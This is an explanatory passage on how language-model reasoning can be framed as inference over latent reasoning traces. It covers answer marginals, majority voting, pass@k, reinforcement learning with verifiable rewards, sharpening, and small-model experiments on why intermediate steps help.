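# Multi-step reasoning in language models as inference over latent variables, and whether sequence-level sharpening explains it

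## Background: a language model as a distribution over reasoning and answers

A large language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Drawing pieces one after another according to these probabilities produces an essay, a computer program or a solution to a mathematics problem. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they give an answer. This practice took its present form with chain-of-thought prompting, which Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* by placing a few worked solutions before each new question.

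In probabilistic terms, a language model that reasons before answering samples a line of reasoning, then samples an answer that depends on it. Much of the research on what reasoning does, and on how further training changes it, starts from this description.

### The probability of a text

Text enters the model as a string of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Write $x$ for the question and $y = (y_1, \dots, y_L)$ for everything the model writes after it. The probability of the whole output is the product of the next-token probabilities:

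$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{L} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. The last token is a special end marker, so the model also assigns a probability to stopping. If the three tokens of a short reply have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, each computed with the earlier tokens in place, the reply has a sequence probability of 0.36.

The probabilities a language model assigns to all finite texts usually sum to 1. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (2022) shows that they can sum to less than 1 even when every next-token distribution sums to 1. The remaining probability is assigned to texts that never end. For example, a model that stops with probability 1/4 at the first step, 1/9 at the second, 1/16 at the third and so on runs forever with probability 1/2. Practical systems cap the length of an output, so the problem is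 mostly theoretical.

The probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks quickly as the text gets longer. A text of a thousand tokens, each with probability 0.99, has a probability of about 0.00004. Researchers therefore usually work with the log-probability, the logarithm of the sequence probability, which is a sum over tokens instead of a product. In this example, it is about −10 with the natural logarithm.

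The mode is the single most probable complete output. Drawing a random output is easy because the model supplies each next-token distribution, but finding the mode can be very hard because a probable opening may lead only to improbable endings. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (Pachet and Roy, 2026) proves that the general problem is NP-hard, which means that an efficient method for it would also efficiently solve satisfiability, the standard hard problem of finding true/false values that make a logical formula true. The proof constructs a model that writes $m$ random bits, one for each variable in the formula. If the bits make the formula true, the model stops. Otherwise it adds one more symbol, chosen at random from two, and then stops. Every output that satisfies the formula has probability $2^{-m}$ and every other output has half that, so the mode gives a solution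 to the formula if one exists. This is a worst-case result, and a particular trained model may well have an obvious mode on a particular question.

Temperature, written $T$, controls how random the sampling is. Before drawing each token, the sampling program raises every candidate's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. As *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) explains, $T = 1$ leaves the model's distribution unchanged; higher values flatten it, and as $T$ approaches 0 the most probable token takes nearly all the probability. For example, a temperature of 0.5 changes probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Applying a low temperature to complete sequences is a different and much harder operation. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (Hu, Jain and colleagues, 2023) points out that the token-by-token version is commonly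 used to approximate it.

### Question, trace and answer

The output of a reasoning model has two parts: a reasoning trace $z$, which is the intermediate text, and a final answer $a$. Many models mark the boundary with a special token. Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026), in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, use the same three letters and call the split "only a parsing convention", since the model assigns probability to one continuous string. The product formula then gives the joint probability of a trace and an answer:

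$$p(z, a \mid x) = p(z \mid x)\, p(a \mid x, z).$$

The factor $p(z \mid x)$ is the probability of writing that trace. The factor $p(a \mid x, z)$ is the probability of the answer once the trace is in place. Someone who wants only the answer has no reason to prefer one route to it over another, and can add them up:

$$m(a \mid x) = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\, p(a \mid x, z).$$

This is the answer marginal, the total probability of an answer over all the traces that end in it. The trace is a latent variable, a quantity in a probability model that is not itself the observed outcome, so one has to sum over it or infer it. A trace can be latent in this sense even when it is visible to the reader. Dohan, Xu and colleagues (2022) gave an early description of this question–thought–answer model in *Language Model Cascades* and noted that summing over all possible strings is infeasible. They observed that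 the most common workaround at the time was to search for one highly probable trace and use it in place of the whole sum.

The answer marginal need not equal the probability that the same model gives to an answer when it has to reply immediately, without a trace. The two are easy to confuse, and *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) rightly distinguishes them in its notation.

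Suppose now that the answer is known and the trace is not. Bayes' rule gives the posterior over traces:

$$p(z \mid x, a) = \frac{p(z \mid x)\, p(a \mid x, z)}{m(a \mid x)}.$$

It starts from the prior, $p(z \mid x)$, and reweights each trace by how strongly that trace leads to $a$.

### A worked example

Take an invented question. A library has 4 shelves with 6 books on each, and readers borrow 5 of the books. How many are left? Suppose that a model can write only three traces and two answers, with these made-up probabilities:

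| Trace $z$ | $p(z \mid x)$ | $p(19 \mid x, z)$ | $p(5 \mid x, z)$ | Joint with 19 | Joint with 5 | Posterior given 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "4 × 6 = 24, and 24 − 5 = 19" | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.315 | 0.035 | 0.525 |
| B: "6 + 6 + 6 + 6 = 24, take away 5" | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.225 | 0.025 | 0.375 |
| C: "4 + 6 = 10, and 10 − 5 = 5" | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.060 | 0.340 | 0.100 |
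| Total | 1.00 | | | 0.600 | 0.400 | 1.000 |

The 0.10 entries are the probability that sound reasoning is followed by a slip, such as copying the number of borrowed books, and the 0.15 is the probability that bad reasoning is followed by the right number. The six joint probabilities sum to 1, and adding down the columns gives $m(19 \mid x) = 0.600$ and $m(5 \mid x) = 0.400$. Dividing the joint probabilities for 19 by 0.600 gives the posterior over traces given that answer. The probability of trace A is then 0.525, up from 0.35, and that of trace C is 0.10, down from 0.40. If the answer is 5 instead, the probability of trace C rises to 0.85.

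The mode of this distribution is a wrong solution, trace C followed by 5, with a probability of 0.340. The correct answer, 19, is still the most probable answer because its probability is summed over traces A and B, although neither alone is more probable than trace C.

Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, work mostly with a simpler case in which the trace determines the answer, so $p(a \mid x, z)$ is always 0 or 1. They argue that a good line of reasoning should leave no doubt about its conclusion. In the library example, the marginals would then be 0.60 and 0.40, and the posterior given 19 would be 0.583 for trace A, 0.417 for trace B and zero for trace C.

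The posterior is easy to calculate with three traces, but real traces can run to thousands of tokens, which makes direct calculation infeasible. A program can easily score a complete text of question, trace and answer, as Hu and colleagues note, but it cannot easily compute the next-token probabilities for writing a trace toward an answer fixed in advance. Pachet and Roy prove a related result about conditioning on later events in a text. Even the total probability that a text ends at a given length is, in general, as hard to compute as the number of solutions of a logical formula.

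The crude alternative is to sample traces and answers from the model and discard every sample that does not end in the target answer $a$. Phan and colleagues calculate that a success then takes $1/m(a \mid x)$ attempts on average. That is fewer than two attempts for the answer 19 above, and a million for an answer with a marginal probability of one in a million.

### Voting and repeated attempts

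Majority voting estimates which answer has the largest marginal probability without computing the marginals exactly. It samples several traces with their answers, ignores the traces and returns the most frequent answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced this method under the name self-consistency. With 40 samples per question, it raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. On the library question, a single sample is right 60% of the time, a vote among three 64.8%, and a vote among 101 about 98%.

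Voting makes the most probable answer more likely to be chosen, even when it is wrong. If the marginals were reversed, with 0.40 on the correct answer, 19, a vote among three samples would be right only 35.2% of the time, and larger votes would be right less often.

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled outputs is correct. For a single problem on which correct answers have total probability $c$,

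$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - c)^k.$$

With $c = 0.40$, where voting fails, pass@3 is 78.4%. A correct output counts without anyone having to pick it out from the others. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore use pass@k in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* to probe the limit of what a model can solve, not to measure its practical usefulness. They also read samples of the traces by hand, because faulty reasoning can produce a correct number, as it sometimes does in trace C.

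Benchmark scores average pass@k over problems, as *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) explains, and for $k > 1$ the average depends on how $c$ varies across problems. Two problems with $c = 0.5$ each have an average pass@1 of 50%, and so does a pair with $c = 1$ and $c = 0$. At $k = 10$, the first pair's average rises to 99.9%, while the second's stays at 50%.

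In practice $c$ is unknown. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, generate $n$ outputs per problem (200 in their case), count the number $s$ that are correct, and compute

$$1 - \binom{n-s}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

the chance that a random selection of $k$ from the $n$ includes a correct one. Putting the observed rate $s/n$ into the simpler formula gives a biased estimate, which for $k$ above 1 is too low on average. Temperature matters here too. For one of their models the best setting was 0.2 for pass@1 but 0.8 for pass@100, where variety among the samples pays off.

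### Base models and reinforcement learning

A base model is the model before the change in training or decoding under discussion, and its distribution serves as the reference. It may already have had training beyond pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Yue and colleagues start from pretrained models in their mathematics experiments, but for programming they follow common practice and start from models already trained to follow instructions.

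Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on its own outputs, with a reward from an automatic correctness check. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models. Training there maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[v(x, y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\!\left(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}\right),$$

where $p_\theta$ is the model in training and $v$ is a fixed reward, 10 points in that report, for a correct output and zero for any other. The KL divergence measures how far the model has moved from a reference model $p_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. For grade-school word problems the check extracts the last number in the output and compares it with the known answer. The reasoning does not enter into it, so trace C followed by 19 would earn the same reward as trace A followed by 19.

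### Two separate claims

The latent-variable claim is that reasoning is sampling or inference over traces. Phan and colleagues state that chain-of-thought methods are latent-variable models, and Hu and colleagues write that "reasoning can be seen as posterior inference".

Part of this claim is true by construction. The product formula applies to any output split into a trace and an answer, so even a model that wrote meaningless filler before each answer would have a joint distribution, a marginal and a posterior. The claim is informative only if the answer depends on what the trace contains, and if averaging over traces, or training a model toward the posterior, improves the answers. A model given a new question has no answer to condition on, so it samples its trace from $p(z \mid x)$ rather than from the posterior. Posterior inference in the strict sense therefore describes training on questions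 with known answers better than it describes ordinary use.

The sharpening claim is that reasoning improves because probability moves toward outputs that are already likely under the base model. The power distribution, for instance, sharpens the base model by raising the probability of each complete output to an exponent above 1 and renormalizing. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) frames the debate about reinforcement learning as whether the trained model is a sharper version of the base model or puts weight on traces that the base model was unlikely to generate.

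RLVR rewards outputs for being correct, not for being likely, so it need not sharpen the model's distribution. In the library example, extreme sharpening of complete outputs leaves only trace C, with the answer 5, while RLVR rewards the answer 19. If RLVR behaves like sharpening in practice, that is because the likely outputs of base models are often correct, which is an empirical fact.

Either claim could hold without the other. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) defines sharpening as tilting a model toward the responses that score highest by its own measure of certainty, which in the main case is the log-probability of the complete response. This definition doesn't involve a trace, and would also apply to a model that answers in one word. Arzhantsev and colleagues accept the latent-variable view but sharpen $m(a \mid x)$ rather than complete outputs,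 because sharpening complete outputs makes different derivations of the same answer compete with one another. Training may also teach a model traces that the base model would almost never have written. The sum over traces would still describe that model's answers, but sharpening would not explain where the new traces came from.

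## Theory and small-model experiments on why intermediate steps help

Language models often answer better when they write out intermediate steps, even though the steps add no new information about the world. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, trace the improvement to the training data. They argue that steps help when a model has seen the parts of a problem together in small groups but has rarely or never seen what the question gives together with what it asks for.

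### Three meanings of "latent"

*Unveiling the Statistical Foundations of Chain-of-Thought Prompting Methods* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) treats the task as the latent variable, rather than the written trace $z$ used in the formulas so far. A prompt with a few solved problems often doesn't state the task they share, so the model has to infer it.

The word can also refer to vectors inside the network. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) studies COCONUT and CODI, two systems that replace written steps with such vectors. Each vector, or "latent thought", is

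$$h_t = F_\theta\big(E(x), e_{1:t}\big), \qquad e_{t+1} = g(h_t),$$

where $E(x)$ is the question in vector form, $F_\theta$ is the network and $g$ turns its output into the next input. After a fixed number of these steps the model goes back to producing words. The question determines every $h_t$, so each question has only one sequence of latent thoughts and there is nothing to sum over. (To add to the confusion, some papers use "latent reasoning" simply for answering without written steps.)

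### Claims that can fail

Since the formula for the answer marginal is true by construction, no experiment can refute it. People who describe reasoning as latent-variable inference usually mean something more, though, and the additional claims can be false:

- The probability that a model gives to an answer when it has to reply at once equals the answer marginal.
- The traces that a model samples follow the correct posterior, so that intermediate facts appear in them as often as they should, given the question.
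- The written steps carry the computation, so that the answer depends on what they contain.

If the direct-answer probability equaled the marginal over reasoning chains, an answer sampled after reasoning would be exactly as likely to be correct as one sampled directly. So the two probabilities differ wherever reasoning makes single sampled answers more accurate.

An ideal Bayesian reasoner would still satisfy the equality, because it could not predict which way further thought would move its beliefs. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, test a version of this condition on forecasting questions, contested opinions from a Reddit forum and acceptance decisions for conference papers. They regress the change in a model's belief during reasoning on its initial belief. The slope would be zero for an ideal Bayesian, but they find positive slopes across many models and prompts,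 so beliefs tended to move further in the direction they already leaned. On forecasting questions with known outcomes, steeper slopes were associated with less accurate answers. The study does not compare the marginal with an immediate answer, because a second model judged the beliefs from the text and the initial belief came from the opening of the output. The results do suggest that departing from the Bayesian ideal can harm as well as help.

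A researcher can check whether sampled traces follow the correct posterior only by knowing the true distribution of the intermediate facts. Nobody knows that distribution for ordinary text, which is one reason to train small models on artificial data.

### A chain with a missing link

Prystawski and colleagues give the example of a question about the climate of France's capital. Wikipedia's page on France names the capital, and its page on Paris describes the climate, but the page on France is unlikely to describe the climate of Paris. A model trained on these pages may do better if it first writes that the capital is Paris.

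In general, suppose that $A$ influences $B$ and $B$ influences $C$, and that the training data contain $A$ with $B$ and $B$ with $C$, but never $A$ with $C$. If $A$ affects $C$ only through $B$, then

$$P(C \mid A) = \sum_B P(C \mid B)\, P(B \mid A).$$

Both factors on the right are easy to learn from the data. The quantity on the left is not.

As a made-up example, suppose each variable is 0 or 1 and matches the one before it with probability 0.8. Given $A = 1$, the true probability that $C = 1$ is $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$. A model with no data on $A$ and $C$ together might guess 0.5. If it has learned the local links slightly too weakly, as 0.77 instead of 0.8, going through $B$ gives $0.77^2 + 0.23^2 = 0.646$, which is much closer to the true value.

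That figure is an average over both values of $B$. A model that samples a single value of $B$ estimates either 0.77 or 0.23, and its mean squared error is 0.053, worse than the 0.032 of the blind guess. Averaging over ten samples cuts the error to 0.006. So in this example, the intermediate step beats the blind guess only when the model averages over more than one sample.

The theorem of Prystawski and colleagues generalizes the example to a chain of any length. The variables $Y_1, \dots, Y_N$ take values in a finite set $\mathcal{X}$, each depends directly only on the one before it, and the training data contain only adjacent pairs. The learner picks the distribution $q$ that minimizes

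$$R(q) = H(p, q) + H(u, q),$$

where $H$ is cross-entropy, $p$ is the distribution of the training data and $u$ is the uniform distribution over all possible sequences. The first term rewards fitting the data, and the second pulls the learner toward uniform guesses. Under these conditions, estimates that go through the intermediate variables have a lower squared bias than direct estimates for every pair of non-adjacent variables. The authors call this difference the reasoning gap.

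The proof has three steps:

1. For adjacent variables, both terms matter, and the best $q$ is a mixture. It puts some weight $w$ between 0 and 1 on the true conditional probability and the rest on the uniform value $1/|\mathcal{X}|$. For non-adjacent variables, only the second term applies, so the direct estimate is exactly $1/|\mathcal{X}|$.
2. Chaining the local mixtures gives another mixture, with a weight $W$ on the true long-range probability. If every link has the same weight, $W$ is $w$ multiplied by itself once per link.
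3. The squared bias of the chained estimate is therefore $(1 - W)^2$ times that of the direct estimate, and this factor is below 1.

In the numerical example, $w = 0.9$ and $W = 0.81$, so the squared bias falls to about 4% of its direct value.

The second step requires the conditional probabilities to be doubly stochastic, meaning they sum to 1 over the values of the earlier variable as well as the later one. The paper states this assumption only in its appendix. Without it, a uniform guess about $B$ may not lead to a uniform guess about $C$. The inequality becomes an equality when the true long-range probability is uniform, since the uniform guess is then correct.

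A more serious limitation is that the uniform term in $R(q)$ determines the learner's predictions for pairs it has never seen. The theorem shows that chaining beats a blind guess, but not that a trained transformer would guess blindly.

### The Bayes-net experiments

Prystawski and colleagues trained transformers on samples from Bayes nets, which are sets of variables linked by arrows. Each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that point to it. Each net had 100 variables with values 0 or 1 and 100 random links, most of them strong. The researchers generated 100 such nets and kept the ten in which distant variables were most informative about one another. In each of the ten, they chose 25 pairs of related variables that were not directly linked and never put both members of a pair in the same training sample.

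Each sample was a short text with lines such as "X42=1". In the local condition, each sample covered a randomly chosen variable and its neighbors in the net, minus a random fifth of them. Neighborhood size followed either a geometric or a Zipf distribution. In one control condition, every sample included nearly all the variables. In another, the neighborhoods came from a different net, so variables that appeared together had little relation to one another. For each net and condition, the team trained a small version of GPT-2, with about 33 million parameters, on one million samples.

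They then asked for the probability of one member of a held-out pair given the other, and compared four ways of getting it:

- Direct prediction reads off the model's probability at once.
- Scaffolded generation first samples values for the variables that separate the pair in the net.
- Free generation lets the model choose which variables to write before it reaches the target.
- Negative scaffolded generation samples the same number of irrelevant variables.

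The methods that use intermediate variables average the final probability over ten samples. Free generation therefore estimates the answer marginal, and the experiment measures how far this marginal is from the direct answer and which of the two is closer to the truth.

When models were trained on local data, free and scaffolded generation were both significantly more accurate than direct prediction. Generating irrelevant variables before the answer did not help, so the gain did not come from the extra tokens alone. Free generation had no substantial advantage when the training samples contained nearly all the variables. When the neighborhoods came from the wrong net, the models had no reliable local relationships to combine step by step.

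The table gives mean squared distances. "Base rate" is the overall probability of the target variable, regardless of the other variable's value.

| Training data | Direct prediction to truth, pairs not held out | Direct prediction to base rate, held-out pairs | Free generation to base rate, held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all variables | 0.013 | 0.086 | 0.123 |
| Local, geometric | 0.004 | 0.115 | 0.124 |
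| Local, Zipf | 0.003 | 0.116 | 0.127 |
| Wrong neighborhoods, geometric | 0.052 | 0.029 | 0.049 |
| Wrong neighborhoods, Zipf | 0.056 | 0.022 | 0.042 |

Intermediate steps are also unnecessary when two variables appeared together in a locally trained model's training data. The model's direct predictions for such pairs are nearly perfect, as the first column of numbers shows.

The other columns are evidence of what a model does when it lacks the data. Prystawski and colleagues write that their models tend to fall back on the base rate, and acknowledge that their theorem, in which guesses are uniform, doesn't explain this. The pattern is clear for the wrong neighborhoods but much weaker for local training, where direct predictions were almost as far from the base rate as the estimates from free generation. Those models apparently did something other than report base rates, even though their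 direct answers were less accurate.

The number of samples mattered, as in the numerical example. Free and scaffolded generation both did worse than direct prediction with one or two samples, and did better only with more than three. This illustrates on a small scale why drawing several traces can help.

Local data also made learning faster. Free generation performed as well after about 200 million tokens of local data as direct prediction did after about 650 million tokens of data containing all the variables, including the test pairs together. With more training, direct prediction could overtake free generation. The reasoning gap persisted in models with 4 million to 87 million parameters, but a model with fewer than 9,000 parameters failed to learn the distribution.

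In the local conditions, about 70% of the freely generated traces contained a set of variables that blocked every path of influence between the known variable and the target. The rest did not, yet free generation was about as accurate as scaffolded generation. The chains were also short, and Prystawski and colleagues note in slides on the paper that a scaffold generally contained only one or two variables.

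### When the task is the latent variable

The Bayes-net models received no worked examples, and the researchers consider the results most relevant to prompts without them. The theory of Hu, Zhang and colleagues instead covers few-shot chain-of-thought prompting, in which the prompt contains several solved problems with their steps.

One of their examples is the task of doubling a country's telephone code. The prompt gives the answer for the United States as 2 and for France as 66, then asks about Japan. GPT-3.5 failed when given only these answers, but correctly answered 162 when the examples also stated the codes, 1 and 33. The answers alone give little indication of what the task is, and the intermediate step makes it obvious.

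In the formal model, a task $\theta$ comes from a prior distribution $\pi$. Each example then consists of an input $z_0$, intermediate steps and an answer $z_H$, generated by

$$z_0 = f_\theta(\zeta), \qquad z_h = F_\theta(z_0, \dots, z_{h-1}, \epsilon_h), \quad h = 1, \dots, H,$$

where $\zeta$ and the $\epsilon_h$ are random noise. Examples of the same task are independent of one another. The language model trains on documents that each contain many examples of a single task.

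With unlimited documents and enough capacity, the model learns this distribution exactly. Its probability for an answer $y$ to a new input $z_0^{\text{new}}$ is then

$$p(y \mid \text{prompt}) = \int p(y \mid z_0^{\text{new}}, \theta)\, \pi(\theta \mid \text{prompt})\, d\theta.$$

This is Bayesian model averaging, which weights the prediction for each task by that task's posterior probability given the prompt. Each prediction, $p(y \mid z_0^{\text{new}}, \theta)$, already sums over the intermediate steps. The result describes the output probabilities of a perfectly trained predictor and doesn't require a separate program inside the network to carry out these operations one by one.

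In this idealized theory, steps in the examples help by making the task easier to identify. Suppose there are only two candidate tasks, equally likely at first. If each example with its steps is four times as probable under the right task as under the wrong one, three examples give odds of 64 to 1 in favor of the right task, or a probability of 98%. If the examples contain only answers and each is 1.5 times as probable, three of them give 77%. In the Bayes-net experiments, the benefit comes instead from steps that the model generates for the question at hand, so evidence for one account is not evidence for the other, although the two are compatible.

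In the journal version of the paper, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) bound the total error by the sum of a pretraining error, which comes from imperfect training, and a prompting error. The prompting error comes from uncertainty about the task and from new questions that don't resemble the examples. If the new question does resemble the examples and the number of possible tasks is finite, the prompting error shrinks in proportion to $e^{-\lambda n}$, where $n$ is the number of examples and $\lambda$ measures how easily an example distinguishes the right task from the others.

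Experiments with small transformers trained to learn random functions from examples tested the exponential rate. The logarithm of the error fell linearly up to about 20 examples when the functions were two-layer neural networks, and up to about 65 when they were decision trees, then leveled off. The benefit of intermediate steps depended heavily on which ones the examples included. For the neural networks, hidden-layer values helped a lot, while output weights helped only slightly.

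They also prove that examples with steps are at least as good as examples without them on average over tasks. Steps can still hurt on a single task. In one test, GPT-4 had to add or subtract cities by their longitudes, so that "Paris + Beijing" is 118. With ten examples in the prompt, it got 59.5% right without steps and 81.5% with the full steps. When the steps contained true but irrelevant facts about population, it got 2.5%. A result about averages allows for such exceptions, but this one is hard to reconcile with ideal Bayesian reasoning, because an ideal reasoner would still have had the same inputs and answers to learn from.

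The theory's assumptions are strong:

- The training data come from the model just described, with independent examples of one task per document. Web text rarely looks like this.
- The right task has positive probability under the prior, and every task that would give different answers is distinguishable from it by a fixed margin.
- To bound the pretraining error, every possible next step must have a probability above some constant, whatever the task and whatever came before. If there are a million possible steps, that constant is at most one in a million.
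- For majority voting, the desired answer is by assumption the most probable answer under the right task.

Given this last assumption, the chance that voting picks the wrong answer falls exponentially with the number of votes. The bound is loose, however. For the library question, where the marginals are 0.60 and 0.40, it gives no guarantee at 101 votes, although voting is then right about 98% of the time. The bound also depends on the correct answer being the most probable one, which is what a user would like to know.

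Hu, Zhang and colleagues also discuss a challenge from Falck and colleagues (2024), who found that GPT-3.5 and other commercial models violate the martingale property, which any Bayesian predictor must satisfy. Intuitively, a Bayesian's predictions should not change much when someone shuffles independent examples. Hu, Zhang and colleagues reply that commercial models may not have been trained on the kind of data the theorem assumes, so the finding doesn't refute it. This reply is logically valid, but it leaves open how far the theorem applies to the models people use.

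### What makes a step easy to learn

Later papers extend the locality idea beyond Bayes nets, and *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (2026) gives an example from arithmetic. A model trained only on single-digit products, multiplication by 10 and addition has never seen $7 \times 26$. It can still compute the answer through $7 \times 2 = 14$, $14 \times 10 = 140$, $7 \times 6 = 42$ and $140 + 42 = 182$, because each step is a type of problem it trained on.

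Wang, Dong and Lei (2026), in *When does Chain-of-Thought Help*, calculate how many examples such a chain saves. They model a problem as $T$ random moves between a finite number of states. A simple learner counts transitions in the examples and always picks the most frequent one. Examples with intermediate steps include every move, while those without them include only the start and end states.

The number of examples a learner needs is proportional to one over the square of the margin, the gap in probability between the best option and the runner-up. In the chain from $A$ to $C$, the margin is 0.6 for each step but 0.36 from end to end. Over ten such steps, the end-to-end margin would be 0.006, and this difference in margins alone would mean the direct learner needs nearly 10,000 times as many examples as one trained on the steps. If every step follows the same rule, an example with steps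 also provides $T$ observations of that rule, which reduces the number of examples needed by a further factor of about $T$. If each step follows its own rule, that saving disappears. Showing the steps can still help, but the theory no longer guarantees it, because in some two-step chains with different rules the smallest single-step margin is below the end-to-end margin.

In *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026) assume locality in the trace itself, with the next token depending only on the last $c$ tokens. Traces are then paths through a network of short contexts, and a model that has learned all the links can combine them into paths it has never seen. They prove that the number of training traces needed to cover nearly all the paths is at most proportional to the number of links, which can be a tiny fraction of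 the number of paths. On artificial data, transformers learned over 95% of the paths, in some cases after training on as few as one in 100 billion of them.

They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, to solve equations. One version answered immediately and got 56.4% right. Another wrote out its operations, such as "divide both sides by 2", but not the resulting equations, and got 58.7%. A third wrote the new equation after every operation and got 97.3%. Intermediate steps therefore helped very little unless each one contained everything the next one needed.

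Trace length is unlikely to explain the difference, given the results of a second task about who knows where an object is. Models that restated each event of a story and then listed everyone's current beliefs reached 86.6%. Models that restated each event but described only the local change reached 43.8%, with traces of broadly similar length.

Relying on the latest step makes a model more vulnerable to errors. When the researchers inserted random operations into the equation traces, the model that wrote every equation lost more accuracy than the one that wrote none, because it tended to carry an error forward. The model that wrote no equations often got the right answer despite incorrect steps. Even without the inserted operations, 16.6% of its correct answers followed faulty reasoning.

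Long chains are a problem in theory too. *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?* (2026) analyzes a model that learns a numerical procedure from worked examples and then continues it for more steps than it saw in training. If each step adds a new error, the squared error grows quadratically with the number of steps. If the procedure is unstable and magnifies earlier errors, the squared error grows exponentially. In the reasoning-gap theorem, the benefit of intermediate steps also shrinks as the chain gets longer. With $w = 0.9$, a chain of two links cuts the squared bias to 4% of the direct estimate's, but a chain of ten links cuts it only to 42%.

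### From known distributions to large models

When researchers build the data themselves, they know the correct probabilities and can remove one condition at a time. The Bayes-net experiments show that local training data are enough to make intermediate steps help, and that in the same setup the benefit disappears when the data aren't local. They can't show that large models benefit for the same reason, because nobody controls which facts appear together in the trillions of tokens those models are trained on.

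*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) is the closest test on larger models. It fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts that link $A$ to $B$ and $B$ to $C$ separately. The models recalled the individual facts perfectly. They did no better than chance when asked to get from $A$ to $C without written steps, but did well when they could write the steps out. GPT-4o therefore depends on written steps to connect separately learned facts, much as a model with 33 million parameters does, at least when it learned those facts in fine-tuning.

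Results are less clear-cut for facts from ordinary training data. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) looked at questions for which a model knew both component facts. The best models combined the facts without written steps over 80% of the time when the connecting link was a country, but about 5% of the time when it was a year. Newer models may combine more facts this way, but the country result already shows that a direct answer need not be a blind guess.

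The failures also have a rival explanation. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) summarizes studies of model internals, which found that a network often retrieves the connecting fact correctly but then fails to use it in its later layers. Writing the fact down would help here too, since the model could then read it as input. Both explanations predict that written steps improve two-step answers, so we can't distinguish them by accuracy alone.

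Two measurements suggest that real reasoning has a good deal of local structure. *The Signal is in the Steps* (2025) used embeddings to compare reasoning text with training data. Single steps matched the training data more closely (similarity 0.935) than whole traces did (0.760). The training data is therefore more likely to contain something like each step than something like the entire solution.

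Nadgir and colleagues restricted Qwen3-14B to the question and its most recent tokens. On grade-school word problems, the model needed a window of only 70 tokens to keep 75% of its normal accuracy, although correct solutions ran to roughly 1,000 tokens. It needed 400 tokens for harder mathematics and 900 for graduate-level science questions. With the same number of randomly chosen earlier tokens instead, it kept 0%, 2% and 27% of its normal accuracy on the three tasks, so recency mattered. The experiment shows that a large model can work mostly from recent context. It does not show whether the model learned to reason because its training data had this local structure, which is much harder to test.

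The artificial tasks also leave out much of what long reasoning traces contain. A Bayes-net model writes down variables until it happens to reach the target. It cannot detect an error and backtrack, and its training used no reward to guide which steps it chooses.

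## Training models by inferring the trace from the answer

Questions with known answers are much easier to collect than worked solutions. The latent-variable account suggests inferring which traces could have led to the known answer, then training the model to write such traces when given only the question.

### The objective and its lower bound

For a question $x$ with correct answer $a$, training can aim to maximize $\log m(a \mid x)$, the log-likelihood of the answer. Computing it exactly would mean summing over every possible trace. Its gradient has a simpler form, which Phan and colleagues derive for the case where the trace determines the answer. In general it is

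$$\nabla \log m(a \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p(z \mid x, a)}\left[\nabla \log p(z, a \mid x)\right].$$

Training a model on traces sampled from the posterior can make the answer more probable, but sampling them is the hard part.

Variational inference replaces the posterior with a distribution $q(z)$ that is easier to sample from. The derivation multiplies and divides by $q(z)$ inside the sum, then uses the fact that the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms:

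$$\log m(a \mid x) = \log \sum_z q(z)\, \frac{p(z \mid x)\, p(a \mid x, z)}{q(z)} \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log p(a \mid x, z)\right] - \mathrm{KL}\!\left(q(z) \,\|\, p(z \mid x)\right).$$

The right-hand side is the evidence lower bound. Its first term favors traces that make the answer likely, and its second term penalizes traces that the model would rarely write from the question alone. The gap between the bound and $\log m(a \mid x)$ is $\mathrm{KL}(q(z) \,\|\, p(z \mid x, a))$, which is zero when $q$ is the posterior.

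In the library example, $\log m(19 \mid x)$ is $\log 0.6$, or −0.51. Using the prior as $q$ gives a bound of −0.82. Averaging over several traces inside the logarithm tightens the bound, and two traces from the prior give −0.65.

Expectation-maximization alternates between sampling traces from the posterior under the current model (the expectation step) and training the model to make those traces more probable (the maximization step). In the library example, if the model could copy the posterior exactly and the probability of each answer given a trace stayed the same, the probability of the faulty trace C would fall from 0.40 to 0.10 after one round and 0.02 after two. The probability of the correct answer would rise from 0.60 to 0.825 and then 0.886. Practical methods differ mainly in how they approximate the expectation step.

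### Keeping the traces that succeed

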